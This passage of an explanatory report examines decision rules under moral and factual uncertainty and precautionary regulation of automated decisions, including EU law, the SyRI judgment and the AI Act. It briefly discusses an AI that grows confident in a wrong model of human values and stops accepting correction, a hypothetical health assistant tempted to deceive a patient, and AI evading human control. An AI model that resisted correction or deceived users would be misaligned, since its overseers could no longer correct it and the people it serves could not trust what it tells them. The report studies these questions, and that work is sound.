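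Yudkowsky answered that a system stops investigating when it expects no more useful evidence, which can happen well before it is certain. He also doubted that any learning rule people can currently write down would end up close to human values. The post identifies the central question as whether the system could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody can correct.

Carey's sign error suggests that it could, at least if the designers make a mistake in the learning rule. Uncertainty about goals is still useful because it gives a system a reason to accept correction while it is learning. But this protection weakens as the system becomes confident, so designers should have another way to switch it off. They also can't just keep the system very unsure. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that too much uncertainty makes a robot less useful, and that the loss grows with the number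 of actions it can choose from.

### When the facts are settled but the right answer is not

In the off-switch game, the human knows what is best, but sometimes nobody does. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) gives the example of a woman with £20, who could buy a restaurant meal or four bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. Even if she knows all of this, she may not know whether she is obliged to give the money away, because she is unsure how much she owes to distant strangers.

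They define an option's "choiceworthiness" under a theory as the strength of the theory's reasons for choosing it. Their default rule is to choose the option with the highest expected choiceworthiness, weighting the choiceworthiness under each theory by one's credence, or degree of belief, in that theory.

Suppose a health assistant could persuade a patient to keep taking a useful medicine by exaggerating the danger of stopping. The assistant has 80% credence in a theory on which only results matter and 20% in a theory on which deception is wrong. Exaggerating has a value of 1 under the first theory and −10 under the second, while telling the plain truth has a value of 0 under both. The expected choiceworthiness of exaggerating is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2, which is below 0, so the assistant tells the truth.

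| Rule | Exaggerate | Tell the truth | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the favoured theory | 1 | 0 | Exaggerate |
| Vote by credence | 80% | 20% | Exaggerate |
| Maximise expected choiceworthiness | −1.2 | 0 | Tell the truth |
| Maximin across theories | −10 | 0 | Tell the truth |

Following the theory with the highest credence is simple, but it ignores how wrong an act would be under the other theories. The choice also depends on how one counts theories. If the results theory were split into five versions with 16% credence each, the theory under which deception is wrong would have the highest credence, at 20%, although nothing about the case had changed.

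### Comparing one theory's numbers with another's

The figure of −1.2 assumes that both theories use the same scale. If the objection to deception were worth −3 instead of −10, the expected value would be 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 and the assistant would exaggerate. The decision depends on whether the objection is more than four times as strong as the benefit, but neither theory provides a way to compare its values with the other's. Some theories only rank options from best to worst, without assigning them numbers. MacAskill and colleagues therefore recommend different rules depending on how far the theories can be compared.

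Even with a common scale, a theory that almost nobody believes can determine the decision if it assigns extreme enough values. If a theory with 0.1% credence assigns an act a value of −1,000,000, it contributes −1,000 to the total. The other theories would have to assign the act more than 1,000 on average to outweigh it. Philosophers call this problem fanaticism. Maximin is more vulnerable to it because it ignores credence and lets any theory on the list rule out an act by assigning it a low enough value.

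### Letting the theories vote

Bogosian (2017), in *Implementation of Moral Uncertainty in Intelligent Machines*, argued that because moral philosophers disagree so widely, designers should make machines "fundamentally uncertain about morality". According to Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), Bogosian outlined a framework but did not supply concrete algorithms or experiments. They supplied both in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*. They wanted a moral theory's influence to depend on its credence, the degree of belief in it, and not on the scale it uses to score actions, so they combined the theories through a voting system.

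"Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty" first proposes Nash voting, in which each moral theory gets the same budget of votes to spend for or against actions, and the system multiplies those votes by its credence in the theory. The paper tests this method on versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit several people unless someone intervenes. In these tests, a utilitarian theory counts everyone harmed, while a deontological theory counts only the harm the agent causes.

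Nash voting had two faults. When there was only one decision to make, each theory's whole budget went to the action it ranked highest, so the theory with more credence won whether two lives were at stake or many. Nash voting also almost never selected a compromise. In one test, the system could push a man in front of the trolley, which the utilitarian theory ranked highest, do nothing, which the deontological theory ranked highest, or divert the trolley towards two people, which was a tolerable second choice under both. Nash voting did not select the second choice.

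Variance voting fixes both faults by dividing each theory's scores by how much they typically vary across the decisions the system faces. Suppose the health assistant's options usually differ by 1 under the results theory and by 2 under the theory that condemns deception. The case for exaggerating becomes 0.8 × 1/1 = 0.8 and the case against becomes 0.2 × 10/2 = 1, so the assistant tells the truth.

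Variance voting has an odd fault of its own, which Ecoffet and Lehman showed by adding a "doomsday" button. With ten people on the main track, the scores are:

| Option | Utilitarian | Deontological |
|---|---|---|
| Divert the trolley towards one person | −1 | −1 |
| Do nothing | −10 | 0 |
| Press the doomsday button | −300 | −10 |

Neither theory ever recommends pressing the button, but including it as an option often changed the decision from diverting the trolley to doing nothing. This happened because the button's score of −300 widens the range of utilitarian scores. The nine lives saved by diverting the trolley are 3% of that range, while the deontological objection to diverting it is 10% of the deontological range.

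Deleting the button would solve this case, but no solution works in every case. Kenneth Arrow proved that any voting rule without randomness has at least one of three defects: it sometimes chooses an option that every voter ranks below another, it lets irrelevant options change the result, or it gives one voter all the power.

### Where do the credences come from?

A bank can check a predicted 0.9 chance of repayment against its records, but no records can show whether 20% is the right credence for a moral theory. *Decision making under moral uncertainty* (Sepielli, 2018) discusses three worries, one of which is whether such probabilities make sense at all. Ecoffet and Lehman left the choice of credences to the designer or to a survey of the people affected.

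Martinho, Kroesen and Chorus (2021) took a more empirical approach in *Computer Says I Don't Know*. They represented a system's moral uncertainty with a statistical model that sorts people into a few classes with different moral preferences, and illustrated this with an AI that makes transport policy. This is a reasonable way to give the public a say, but the share of people who hold a view is not the probability that the view is right. For example, a system based on a survey of a society that accepted slavery would have given abolition a low weight.

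Language models learn many moral views from their training text, but they probably don't weigh them consistently. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tested whether models' choices in moral trade-offs could have come from any process that ranks values. In most sets of choices, the rankings were weak or unstable. A model can therefore give acceptable answers to individual moral questions without having stable priorities.

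Models may also give a definite answer when a decision is close. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) found that people choosing which of two patients should receive a kidney often declined to decide, while language models rarely declined. A hospital that relied on these models could mistake a close decision for a clear one.

Developers have tried to address this with instructions. *Rule-Based Moral Principles for Explaining Uncertainty in Natural Language Generation* (2025) proposes three rules for a model that is unsure: act conservatively, refer ambiguous cases to experts and admit the limits of automated systems. These rules mostly concern doubt about facts. *MET* (2026) addresses moral doubt directly by asking a model to choose from a list of methods that includes following the most probable theory, maximising expected value and maximin. In the medicine example, the first method favours exaggerating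 and the other two favour telling the truth, so the model's choice of method can settle the moral question before it has considered the patient.

### Is hedging between theories a form of caution?

Giving some weight to theories one doubts looks like ordinary prudence, much like insuring a house that will probably not burn down. The comparison holds best when every theory the system gives any credence ranks the same option highest. MacAskill and colleagues say there is then an important objection to choosing anything else, and the system can recognize it without converting value between theories.

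When the theories disagree, hedging requires moral judgements of its own. Somebody has to decide which theories to include, how much credence each deserves, how to compare their scales and how much extra weight to give the worst case. Maximising expected choiceworthiness gives the worst case no extra weight, so a system that follows this rule is not especially cautious about morality. It avoided exaggerating only because the objection was large, and it would have exaggerated if the benefit had been worth 3.

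Ittay Nissan-Rozen has argued that one cannot plausibly hedge against moral and factual uncertainty at the same time. MacAskill and colleagues reject the argument, partly because how much risk people should take is itself a moral question, and people may be unsure of the answer. That seems right, but it means that a rule for hedging cannot be morally neutral. It also leads to a regress, another of Sepielli's worries, because a person who is unsure which theory is right may also be unsure which rule to use when unsure, and so on.

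Even doing nothing, the usual safe default, favours some moral theories over others. In the trolley problem, it is the best option under the deontological theory but can be the worst under the utilitarian theory, apart from pressing the doomsday button. A designer who programs a system to hold back whenever moral theories conflict is in effect siding with those that treat causing harm as worse than allowing it. That may be a good choice for a health assistant, whose patients can ask a doctor instead, but the designer still needs to justify it on moral grounds.

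Designers can at least publish the point at which the decision would change. For the health assistant, with credences of 80% and 20%, they could say that it will not exaggerate if the objection to deception is more than four times as strong as the benefit to the patient. Patients and doctors could then dispute that threshold, or the credences behind it, without settling which moral theory is true.

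## How has the law applied precaution to automated decisions?

European law has the most developed rules on precaution. Lawmakers first wrote them for the environment, food and chemicals, and have since applied parts of them to data protection and AI, often without using the word "precaution".

### The European Commission's guidelines of 2000

The EU's treaties have based environmental policy on the precautionary principle since 1992, but they do not define it. The standard guide to its use is the European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000), which allows officials to invoke the principle when a scientific evaluation has found possible dangers to the environment or to human, animal or plant health but cannot determine the risk with enough certainty. A vague fear or a wish to keep out foreign goods is therefore not enough.

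The legal scholar Elizabeth Fisher summarised the procedure in four steps:

1. Experts assess the risk and identify what remains uncertain.
2. Decision-makers choose whether to act, given how much risk they consider acceptable for society.
3. An open process that includes the people affected compares the consequences of different forms of action and of inaction.
4. Decision-makers choose the measures.

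The Commission treats the second step as a political judgement and accepts that doing nothing may be right. If officials act, the measure can be as mild as a research project. Any measure should pass six tests, which the table applies to a tool that flags welfare claims for fraud. The Commission was not thinking of software, so the right-hand column is only an illustration.

| A measure should be | For a fraud-detection tool |
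|---|---|
| Proportional to the chosen level of protection | Ban the tool only if nothing milder protects claimants well enough |
| Non-discriminatory | Treat comparable tools alike, whoever makes them |
| Consistent with similar measures | Follow the rules for comparable tools whose risks are well understood |
| Based on the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting | Compare the harm to innocent claimants with the fraud that would otherwise continue |
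| Open to review | Loosen or tighten the restriction as evidence arrives |
| Able to assign responsibility for producing evidence | Decide whether the vendor, the agency or a regulator must test the tool |

The comparison of costs and benefits includes whether the public would accept each option, and it gives health priority over economic considerations. A precautionary measure lasts as long as the science is inconclusive and the risk still seems too high. The last test matters because a measure could last forever if nobody did the research.

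The Commission's position on the burden of proof is stricter than the Rio Declaration's and milder than the Wingspread statement's. Companies must show that medicines, pesticides and food additives are safe before selling them. For most other products, according to EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, consumers and their associations must demonstrate the danger. Officials can shift the burden to a producer in a particular case, but the Commission refused to make this a general rule.

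The Commission also confined the principle to decisions about managing risk, and distinguished it from the caution that scientists use when they assess data. The legal scholar Nicolas de Sadeleer disagrees and wants assessors to apply precaution from the start. His view suits algorithms better, because a developer who decides which cases to test and what counts as an error can make a tool look safe before any official sees the results.

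### What data protection law already does

The Commission's guidelines concern health and the environment, so they do not cover lending or hiring algorithms. Mazur (2019), in *Automated Decision-Making and the Precautionary Principle in EU Law*, argued for extending them to automated decisions, because these also have effects that are hard to foresee and can harm whole groups. Mazur thinks the principle might apply directly to systems that affect health, such as RiskER, which predicts who will need hospital treatment. For other systems, it could guide how institutions carry out their existing duties.

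Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, prohibits decisions made solely by automated means if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The rule is precautionary in form, since nobody has to prove that a particular automated decision was worse than a human one. But it allows such a decision if the person explicitly consents, a contract makes it necessary, or a law authorises it.

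Mazur doubted that Article 22 was enough, because people can consent to processing whose results they cannot predict, and because the article protects individuals but not communities. It was also unclear how much human involvement would take a decision outside the rule. The EU's Court of Justice partly answered this in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. Lenders and credit agencies therefore cannot avoid the rule simply by having an employee pass the score on.

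Article 35 requires a data protection impact assessment before any processing that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. Mazur compared this duty with the four steps of precaution:

| Step | In a GDPR impact assessment |
|---|---|
| Identify an uncertain risk | Present, because a likely high risk triggers the assessment |
| Decide whether to act | Implied, because the assessment comes before the processing |
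| Compare action and inaction openly | Missing |
| Choose measures | Present |

The organisation that wants to use the data writes the assessment. It must seek the views of the people affected only "where appropriate", and it does not have to publish the result. Article 35 does require it to consider whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, so it should make some comparison with alternatives, but by then it has usually decided what it wants to do.

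A hypothetical example shows why both halves of the missing step matter. Suppose a welfare agency checks 500 claims a year at random, finds 25 frauds and investigates 475 innocent people, 50 of whom live in one poor district. A new tool also selects 500 claims, but it finds 100 frauds and investigates 400 innocent people, 300 of them in that district. Assessors who consider only the tool will count 400 needless investigations and may recommend rejecting it. Comparing the tool with inaction shows that it investigates 75 fewer innocent people and catches four times as many frauds, but also that innocent residents of the poor district face six times as many investigations. Those residents are the people most likely to object, but nobody has to consult them in a private assessment.

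Mazur proposed that national expert bodies help regulators review these assessments, work with outside organisations and consider alternatives, as happens in environmental impact assessments. This would require little new legislation. One objection is that if an agency publicly explains how its fraud detector works, people can learn to evade it. A Dutch court considered that argument the following year.

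### The SyRI judgment

SyRI, short for *Systeem Risico Indicatie*, was a legal instrument that the Dutch government used to look for fraud in benefits, allowances and taxes. *Social Welfare, Risk Profiling and Fundamental Rights* explains that SyRI let the authorities link data from many agencies and generate fraud-risk reports on people. The law allowed 17 categories of data, including work, housing, education, debts and health insurance. An intermediary body replaced names with codes, combined the files and ran them through a risk model. Officials then restored the identities behind the matches and analysed those cases further. A risk report marked a person as worth investigating but did not establish fraud.

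Civil society groups sued, and The Hague District Court ruled in February 2020 that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights (*SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*, 2020, English version of the judgment). The state had refused to disclose the risk model or the indicators it used, arguing that people could change their behaviour to avoid detection. The law also did not require the authorities to tell people that SyRI had processed their data.

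The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but objected that neither they nor the people affected could check how the state pursued it. The two sides disagreed about whether SyRI used self-learning methods, and the court could not tell who was right. The authorities had used the system only in "problem districts", which created a risk of bias against poorer people and immigrants, and without access to the model nobody could check whether that had happened. In a key paragraph, translated by Bouter (2020), the court found that the law was "insufficiently transparent and verifiable" and did not strike a "fair balance" between its social importance and the intrusion into private life. The court also considered the principles that authorities should collect data for a specific purpose and use no more than they need. It declared the SyRI provisions non-binding, and the government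 did not appeal.

The court reasoned mainly about proportionality. Under Article 8, a state that interferes with private life must show that the interference is necessary, proportionate to its aim and no more intrusive than the alternatives. Combining 17 categories of data about someone already interferes with their private life, so the court did not need to predict an uncertain harm, which is the starting point for a precautionary principle.

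The result still resembled precaution in one respect, because the state bore the consequences of the missing evidence. The claimants did not have to prove that SyRI had wrongly flagged anyone, which they could hardly have done without the model. The judges also said that a state has a special responsibility to strike the right balance when it adopts new technology. The ruling gives public bodies the incentive that Arcuri wanted for manufacturers, because an agency that cannot show how its system works may lose the right to use it. But the court did not forbid automated fraud detection, and a more open system that used a narrower range of data might have passed.

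Two months later, the Council of Europe, which oversees the human rights convention, adopted a recommendation to its member states on the human rights impacts of algorithmic systems. Under its part on "precautionary measures", states should assess a system's effects on human rights before they adopt it and regularly afterwards. The recommendation also provides that trade secrets should not prevent an effective assessment. It is not binding, but it comes closer than the GDPR to using precaution as a general rule for algorithms.

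### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act (2024) sets binding rules for AI systems according to their risk. It bans a few practices, including social scoring, building facial recognition databases by indiscriminate scraping, and predicting from a person's profile alone that they will commit a crime. Police may use live facial recognition in public only in narrow circumstances, such as a search for a missing person.

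The next level, "high-risk" AI, covers most of the decisions relevant to this report. It includes systems that sort job applications, score borrowers, grade exams or determine eligibility for welfare, and AI used as a safety component in products such as medical devices. Chatbots and some other systems must meet transparency rules, such as telling people they are talking to a machine. The Act imposes few requirements on other systems.

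The provider of a high-risk system must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, then reduce them through design as far as technically feasible. This includes risks from "reasonably foreseeable misuse", such as a busy doctor relying too heavily on a diagnostic tool. Any remaining risk must be acceptable. The Act sets no numerical threshold for acceptable risk, and it is hard to see what one would be for harms such as discrimination. Providers must show compliance before they sell the system, which moves the burden of proof towards them. But for most of the listed uses, including hiring and lending, the provider checks its own compliance.

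High-risk systems also need human oversight suited to their risk, autonomy and context. Overseers must be able to override the output or stop the system, and the design must help them stay aware of automation bias. Organisations that use the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. These conditions are sensible and require more than a human signature, but they do not explicitly require anyone to measure whether overseers correct more mistakes than they introduce.

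Public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and businesses that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance must also assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. They must describe who will be affected, what harm those people could suffer, how oversight will work and what will happen if something goes wrong, including how to complain, and then notify a regulator. The step that Mazur found missing from the GDPR is largely missing here too, since the assessment need not compare the system with leaving things as they are, and consulting the people affected is optional.

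Most of these duties do not apply yet. The bans took effect in February 2025, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules, as the National Law Review reported. The rules for listed uses such as hiring, credit and welfare now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Those for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The technical standards that companies need to comply were not ready, so keeping the old dates would have created confusion. But the delay lets banks and welfare agencies use high-risk systems without these safeguards for 16 more months, although the GDPR and discrimination law still apply.

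The Omnibus also banned AI-generated child sexual abuse material and AI apps that create fake nude images of people, starting on 2 December 2026. This ban was hardly precautionary, because the harm was already well documented.

### Is the AI Act precautionary or proportionate?

Some legal scholars read the Act as a blend of precaution and proportionality. On this view, the bans are precautionary because they stop practices that could do grave damage to society, without waiting for anyone to measure that damage. The lower levels are proportionate, with lighter duties for smaller risks. The high-risk rules resemble ALARP, an industrial safety standard under which a company must make a risk "as low as reasonably practicable" and may stop only when reducing it further would take effort grossly out of proportion to the gain.

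Critics object that the EU's AI Act is not truly based on risk, partly because it includes no general weighing of risks against benefits. EU law on medical devices does, so the maker of an opaque but very accurate diagnostic system can argue that its benefits outweigh the drawbacks of opacity. It is unclear whether that argument counts under the AI Act. The Commission must consider benefits when it adds new high-risk uses to the Act, but only as one factor among many.

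Critics also complain about the evidence behind the law. The Commission acknowledged that robust evidence of harm from AI was scarce, and it relied heavily on a public consultation when it drafted the law. Legislators then added prohibitions and high-risk categories with little explanation. The resulting fixed list can be both too broad and too narrow. A tool that finds duplicate records may count as high-risk because of the sector it serves, and its provider must then document why it deserves an exemption. A health chatbot that is not legally a medical device may escape most of the rules even though it could hurt patients.

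The complaint about evidence is weaker against a precautionary law. Evidence was scarce partly because nobody was required to monitor AI systems or report incidents, and waiting for proof would have rewarded the lack of reporting. But the Commission's own guidelines from 2000 call for the fullest possible scientific evaluation and a comparison of the costs and benefits of acting and not acting. Under those guidelines the critics have a point, because legislators still have to explain why a use is on the list. The Commission could fix this when it revises the list, provided that it uses the incident reports and monitoring data that the Act will generate.

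A deeper objection is that fundamental rights should not be treated as risks to be weighed at all. Risk analysis adds up harms across society, so a large benefit to many people can hide a severe injustice to a few. A court decides whether a right has been violated, and a good average outcome does not excuse a violation. In the SyRI judgment, for example, the court did not ask how much fraud would justify a secret risk model. For this reason, the AI Act cannot replace rights that individuals can enforce in court. Risk rules are still useful because a provider's tests can prevent some violations, while a court usually acts after a system is in use.

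### Clinical decision support

The older law of precaution fits medicine most naturally, because the danger is to health. The Rathenau Instituut's *The precautionary principle and clinical decision support systems in healthcare* applies the principle to software that warns staff about unusual readings or suggests treatments. The institute, a Dutch research body that studies technology and society, identifies three risks: decisions may lose a doctor's human understanding, responsibility may become unclear, and bias may go unnoticed.

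Its example of bias is an American algorithm that selected patients for extra care. The algorithm used the cost of past treatment as a sign of need. Black patients had used less healthcare for social and economic reasons, so the algorithm ranked them below white patients who were equally ill.

According to the Rathenau Instituut, these risks are uncertain because some learning systems are unpredictable and hospitals are complicated, with varying staff, rules and patients. Another reason is that people disagree about what makes a medical decision good, since it should be explainable and respect the patient's dignity as well as be accurate. More test data would reduce the uncertainty about systems and hospitals but would not settle this disagreement.

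The institute concludes that precaution is relevant in some cases and can lead to a temporary ban. It also recommends the milder measures of building transparency into the design, involving future users early, and agreeing beforehand on how to judge the system. These are easier to defend as a general policy. The institute points out that a faulty system advising on an epidemic could do far more damage than one that helps a GP's assistant with referrals, so a ban on the whole category would fail the Commission's test of proportionality. A temporary ban on one system makes sense if the hospital uses the time to test it, as the Swedish researchers did with breast screening software before it became routine. The article does not estimate how many patients would be worse off while they waited.

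### Proposals from 2026

In Britain, where the AI Act does not apply, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights has called for stricter rules. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026), concludes that existing law leaves gaps and lets developers pass liability to the organisations that use their systems. Those organisations often have fewer resources and are less able to spot the risks. The committee's summary, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, adds that regulators cannot test systems before release or block dangerous ones.

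The Joint Committee on Human Rights wants a new law with lighter duties for low-risk systems and a single independent regulator. Companies throughout the supply chain would have to look for risks to human rights, and people would have a right to know when AI affects decisions about them. The committee also holds that the presence of a "human in the loop" does not by itself amount to meaningful human involvement.

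Two of the committee's proposals are strongly precautionary. Systems with a high risk of harming human rights would need approval before anyone could supply or use them, which is stricter than the EU's reliance on self-assessment for most listed uses. The committee would also ban some uses, after a public consultation on the details. Rijo (2026) reports in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* that the bans would extend to developing very powerful AI that risks widespread and very serious harm, including by evading human control. They would not require proof that the harm would happen. How well this worked would depend on how much evidence of risk the law required, since almost any powerful system carries some risk.

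In November, a second British committee reached similar conclusions about the most advanced models. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists gaps including the lack of safety evidence before release, the lack of any power to halt deployment, and the lack of safeguards for irreversible releases. None of these proposals is law. The government's reply to the human rights committee was due on 14 November, and the Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026) complained on 1 December that the reply had still not appeared.

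The European Commission's ethics advisers and chief scientific advisers issued a joint statement on 16 November. The Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence* recommends letting lower-risk uses advance faster and requiring stronger testing, oversight and safeguards for those that are high-risk, highly autonomous or difficult to reverse. Reversibility is a useful addition to the AI Act's list of sectors. A lender can at least partly correct a wrongly refused loan, but nobody can recall a model after thousands of people have downloaded it. The criterion also revives the Rio Declaration's concern with "serious or irreversible damage".

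The advisers also want Europe to be able to evaluate AI independently of the companies that make it, and to learn from failures and near misses. This would ease the shortage of evidence that critics of the AI Act complain about. DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026) lists keeping the rules strong among the statement's four recommendations. The advisers made it less than four months after the Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties.

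### A contrasting approach in the United States

The US federal government has relied mostly on voluntary guidance for AI. The best-known example is the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which helps organisations identify, measure and manage risks. The framework covers much of the same ground as the AI Act's risk management duties, but companies are not legally required to follow it.

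Older laws still apply to particular decisions. For example, an American lender that refuses a loan must give its reasons, whether or not software made the decision. Some states have also passed AI rules. This approach lets companies adopt new systems sooner and avoids fixing legal categories before anyone understands the technology. It also relies more on people who have already been harmed to challenge decisions, and they must first find out that an algorithm was involved. The SyRI claimants did not know how the model worked either, but European human rights law required the state to justify it.

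## Does the precautionary principle give consistent advice?

Under the European Commission's guidelines, officials should compare the consequences of acting with those of doing nothing. Critics think the precautionary principle adds nothing useful to this comparison. In their view, a strong version of the principle rules out every option, including the precaution itself, while a weak version rules out only what a sensible person would already avoid. Daniel Steel, who defends the principle, calls this the dilemma objection.

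### When every option carries a risk

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Precautions & nature* that the strongest forms of the principle are incoherent. Precautions create risks too, so anyone who must avoid every step that might cause harm may have to reject both an activity and a ban on it. For example, when governments phased out CFCs, gases that were damaging the ozone layer, manufacturers switched to substitutes. Some proved toxic in animal tests, and their higher price slowed the spread of refrigeration in poorer countries.

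The hypothetical fraud tool from the previous section raises the same difficulty, because the agency investigates innocent claimants whether it uses the tool or random checks. A rule against any method that threatens innocent people would forbid both.

Steel answers that precautions must be proportional, which requires consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that the version of the principle used to justify a precaution must not also rule it out. Efficiency means that, among consistent precautions, decision-makers should prefer those with lower costs and fewer side effects.

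Suppose the agency's rule is to avoid any method that credible evidence links to investigations of innocent people. Banning the tool fails the consistency test, because the agency would return to random checks, and equally credible evidence links those to the same harm. The agency could instead apply its rule to a more serious harm, such as wrongly stopping a family's income, and require an officer to review each case before payments stop. That precaution passes if the review itself leaves no family without money. If one officer catches as many mistakes as three, using one is more efficient.

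This is a good answer to the objection that the principle leads to paralysis. But it requires the agency to study the harm its precautions cause as carefully as the harm the tool causes, because an agency that studies only the tool can make almost any restriction look consistent.

Other defenders limit the kinds of threat that count. Most require a minimum level of plausibility, which Hopster notes Henry Shue calls the "anti-paranoia requirement". Taleb's *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014) reserves the principle for harm that spreads through a whole system and could end in irreversible ruin, such as human extinction. Few everyday choices carry that risk, whether one acts or not, so the paralysis mostly disappears. But the principle then gives lenders and welfare agencies no guidance.

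### Are weak versions trivial?

Critics call the weak version trivial because no reasonable person demands full scientific certainty before taking care.

Decision-makers have nevertheless often waited for something close to proof, as they did with asbestos. Steel therefore treats the weak version as a test for decision rules. It excludes any rule under which scientific uncertainty regularly prevents action against a serious threat.

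Henry and Henry state a similar idea mathematically in *Formalization and applications of the Precautionary Principle* (2002; published in a journal in 2026). They define a non-precautionary planner as one who considers only the options whose odds science has settled and picks the best of those. They prove that, for a wide range of preferences, this is worse than considering every option.

In one of their examples, two scientific theories both give an even chance of a good result. The first gives a 1% chance of catastrophe and a 5% chance of a windfall, and the second reverses those figures. An investment pays −110 in a catastrophe, −10 in an ordinary bad year, 10 in an ordinary good year and 110 in a windfall. Its average payoff is 4 under the first theory and −4 under the second. A hedged investment pays −20 in any bad year and 11 in any good one, so its average payoff is −4.5 under both.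 The non-precautionary planner has to choose the hedge because only its odds are the same under both theories, even though its average payoff is lower under each.

That planner errs by being too timid, so the result is an argument for using uncertain evidence, not for caution itself. Henry and Henry also describe the opposite mistake. A local authority that has uncertain evidence that a school's building materials are a health hazard may find it easiest to ignore the evidence and spend nothing.

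The weak version is therefore incomplete, though not trivial. A welfare agency that accepts it can no longer use lack of proof as an excuse for inaction, but it still needs another way to choose between an appeal process, a pilot and a ban.

### Peterson's theorem

The philosopher Martin Peterson argued in 2006 that the precautionary principle cannot be used to choose between actions, because it conflicts with other requirements of rational choice. In *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, Boyer-Kassem (2017) sets out the four premises of Peterson's more powerful theorem, in which a "fatal" outcome is one bad enough to pass some cut-off.

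1. Precaution: if one option is sufficiently more likely than another to have a fatal outcome, choose the other. This applies only if the two fatal outcomes are equally bad and neither is negligibly unlikely.
2. Trade-offs, which Peterson calls the Archimedean condition: if a very good outcome becomes less likely and a merely good one more likely, some reduction in the chance of a fatal outcome would exactly make up for it.
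3. Dominance: if one option turns out at least as well as another whatever happens, do not prefer the other.
4. Ordering: all the options can be ranked, and the ranking contains no cycles.

Peterson proves that no decision-maker can satisfy all four. The conflict is easiest to see with numbers, although the theorem does not depend on them. Suppose only a loss of 10 counts as fatal.

| Option | Gain 10 | Gain 5 | Lose 5 | Lose 10 |
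|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Careful | 15% | 35% | 35% | 15% |

Both options are worth 0 on average. Someone who accepts trade-offs can consider them equally good, because the careful option's lower chance of disaster makes up for its lower chance of a large gain. But if a 25% chance of disaster is sufficiently higher than a 15% chance, the precaution premise requires the careful option. Peterson gives up that premise and concludes that the precautionary principle can guide beliefs or procedures but not the choice of an action.

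Boyer-Kassem accepts the proof but disputes its premises. The theorem requires a list of possible outcomes, whereas many writers think precaution matters most when the list is incomplete, as it was before anyone knew that CFCs harmed the ozone layer. The trade-off premise also assumes that ordinary gains can compensate for a greater risk of catastrophe, which defenders of precaution deny.

Boyer-Kassem's last objection is that Peterson's precaution premise compares only the most likely fatal scenario for each option. Suppose a team can repair a nuclear leak by either of two methods. The first would kill the team in one scenario, which has a 20% chance, and the second would kill it in five scenarios, which have an 8% chance each. The premise favours the second method because 8% is lower than 20%, even though that method's total chance of killing the team is 40%. If an analyst merges the five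 scenarios into one, the premise favours the first method instead.

*Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (Peterson 2017) rejects these objections, and *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent* (Boyer-Kassem 2017) defends them. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (Stewart 2025) re-derives the theorem from much weaker assumptions. It allows for incomparable probabilities and values, drops the dominance and ordering premises, and lets the list of outcomes be provisional. Its trade-off premise requires only that, in at least one pair of options, the one with a sufficiently higher chance of catastrophe is still acceptable. Even this weaker premise contradicts the precaution premise almost immediately.

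Someone can consistently refuse to accept a higher risk of catastrophe in exchange for any benefit, so "incoherent" seems too strong a word for the result. But few institutions could follow such a rule. A hospital that counted any death as a catastrophe would have trouble offering hip replacements, which relieve pain but add a small risk of death. Anyone who would accept even one such exchange needs a precautionary rule that specifies its exceptions.

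### Trade-offs first or precaution first?

Stewart suggests using the two kinds of reasoning one after the other. The decision-maker starts with a range of plausible probabilities and keeps every option that has the highest expected value under at least one of them. If several options remain, the decision-maker chooses the one whose lowest expected value across the range is highest.

The agency choosing whether to deploy, pilot or reject a tool can use this rule. Suppose experts can agree only that the chance of harm is between 5% and 30%. With the values given at the start of this report, all three options survive the first step. At 30%, deploying is worth −23, piloting −1 and rejecting 0, so the agency rejects the tool. If the range is 5% to 7%, only deployment survives, so the agency deploys the tool.

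Paul Bartha, Tyler DesRoches and Steel have proposed the reverse order, in which the decision-maker first avoids catastrophe and then maximises expected value. If a loss of 100 is a catastrophe and a loss of 8 is not, the agency would run a pilot when the range is 5% to 7%. Both procedures give definite advice in this case, but their advice differs. The choice between them depends on whether an ordinary benefit ever justifies a 5% to 7% chance of catastrophe, a moral question that neither procedure resolves.

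### Gardiner's conditions applied to two systems

Stephen Gardiner restricts maximin to cases that meet four conditions, which avoids the need for an exceptionless rule. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows why it matters whether probabilities are known. In its example, one option yields 7 or 6 and another yields 15 or 5. Maximin favours the first because its worst outcome is better. If the better scenario has a 99% chance, the first option has an expected value of only 6.99, compared with 14.9 for the second.

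The table applies Gardiner's conditions, adapted from the philosopher John Rawls, to a welfare-fraud classifier that can stop payments and to a film recommender.

| Condition for using maximin | Fraud classifier | Film recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities are unavailable or very unreliable | Holds before local testing, may fail afterwards | Fails, because the company observes users' choices constantly |
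| Gains above the guaranteed minimum matter little | Doubtful | Fails, because better suggestions are the point of the system |
| The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes | Holds if families can lose their income by mistake | Fails, because the usual harm is a wasted evening |
| The threats are realistic | Holds | Holds, but the threat is trivial |

Maximin is clearly wrong for the film recommender, which fails three conditions. A company can release it and correct it later. The answer might change for a system that recommends videos to children, because some possible outcomes would be much worse.

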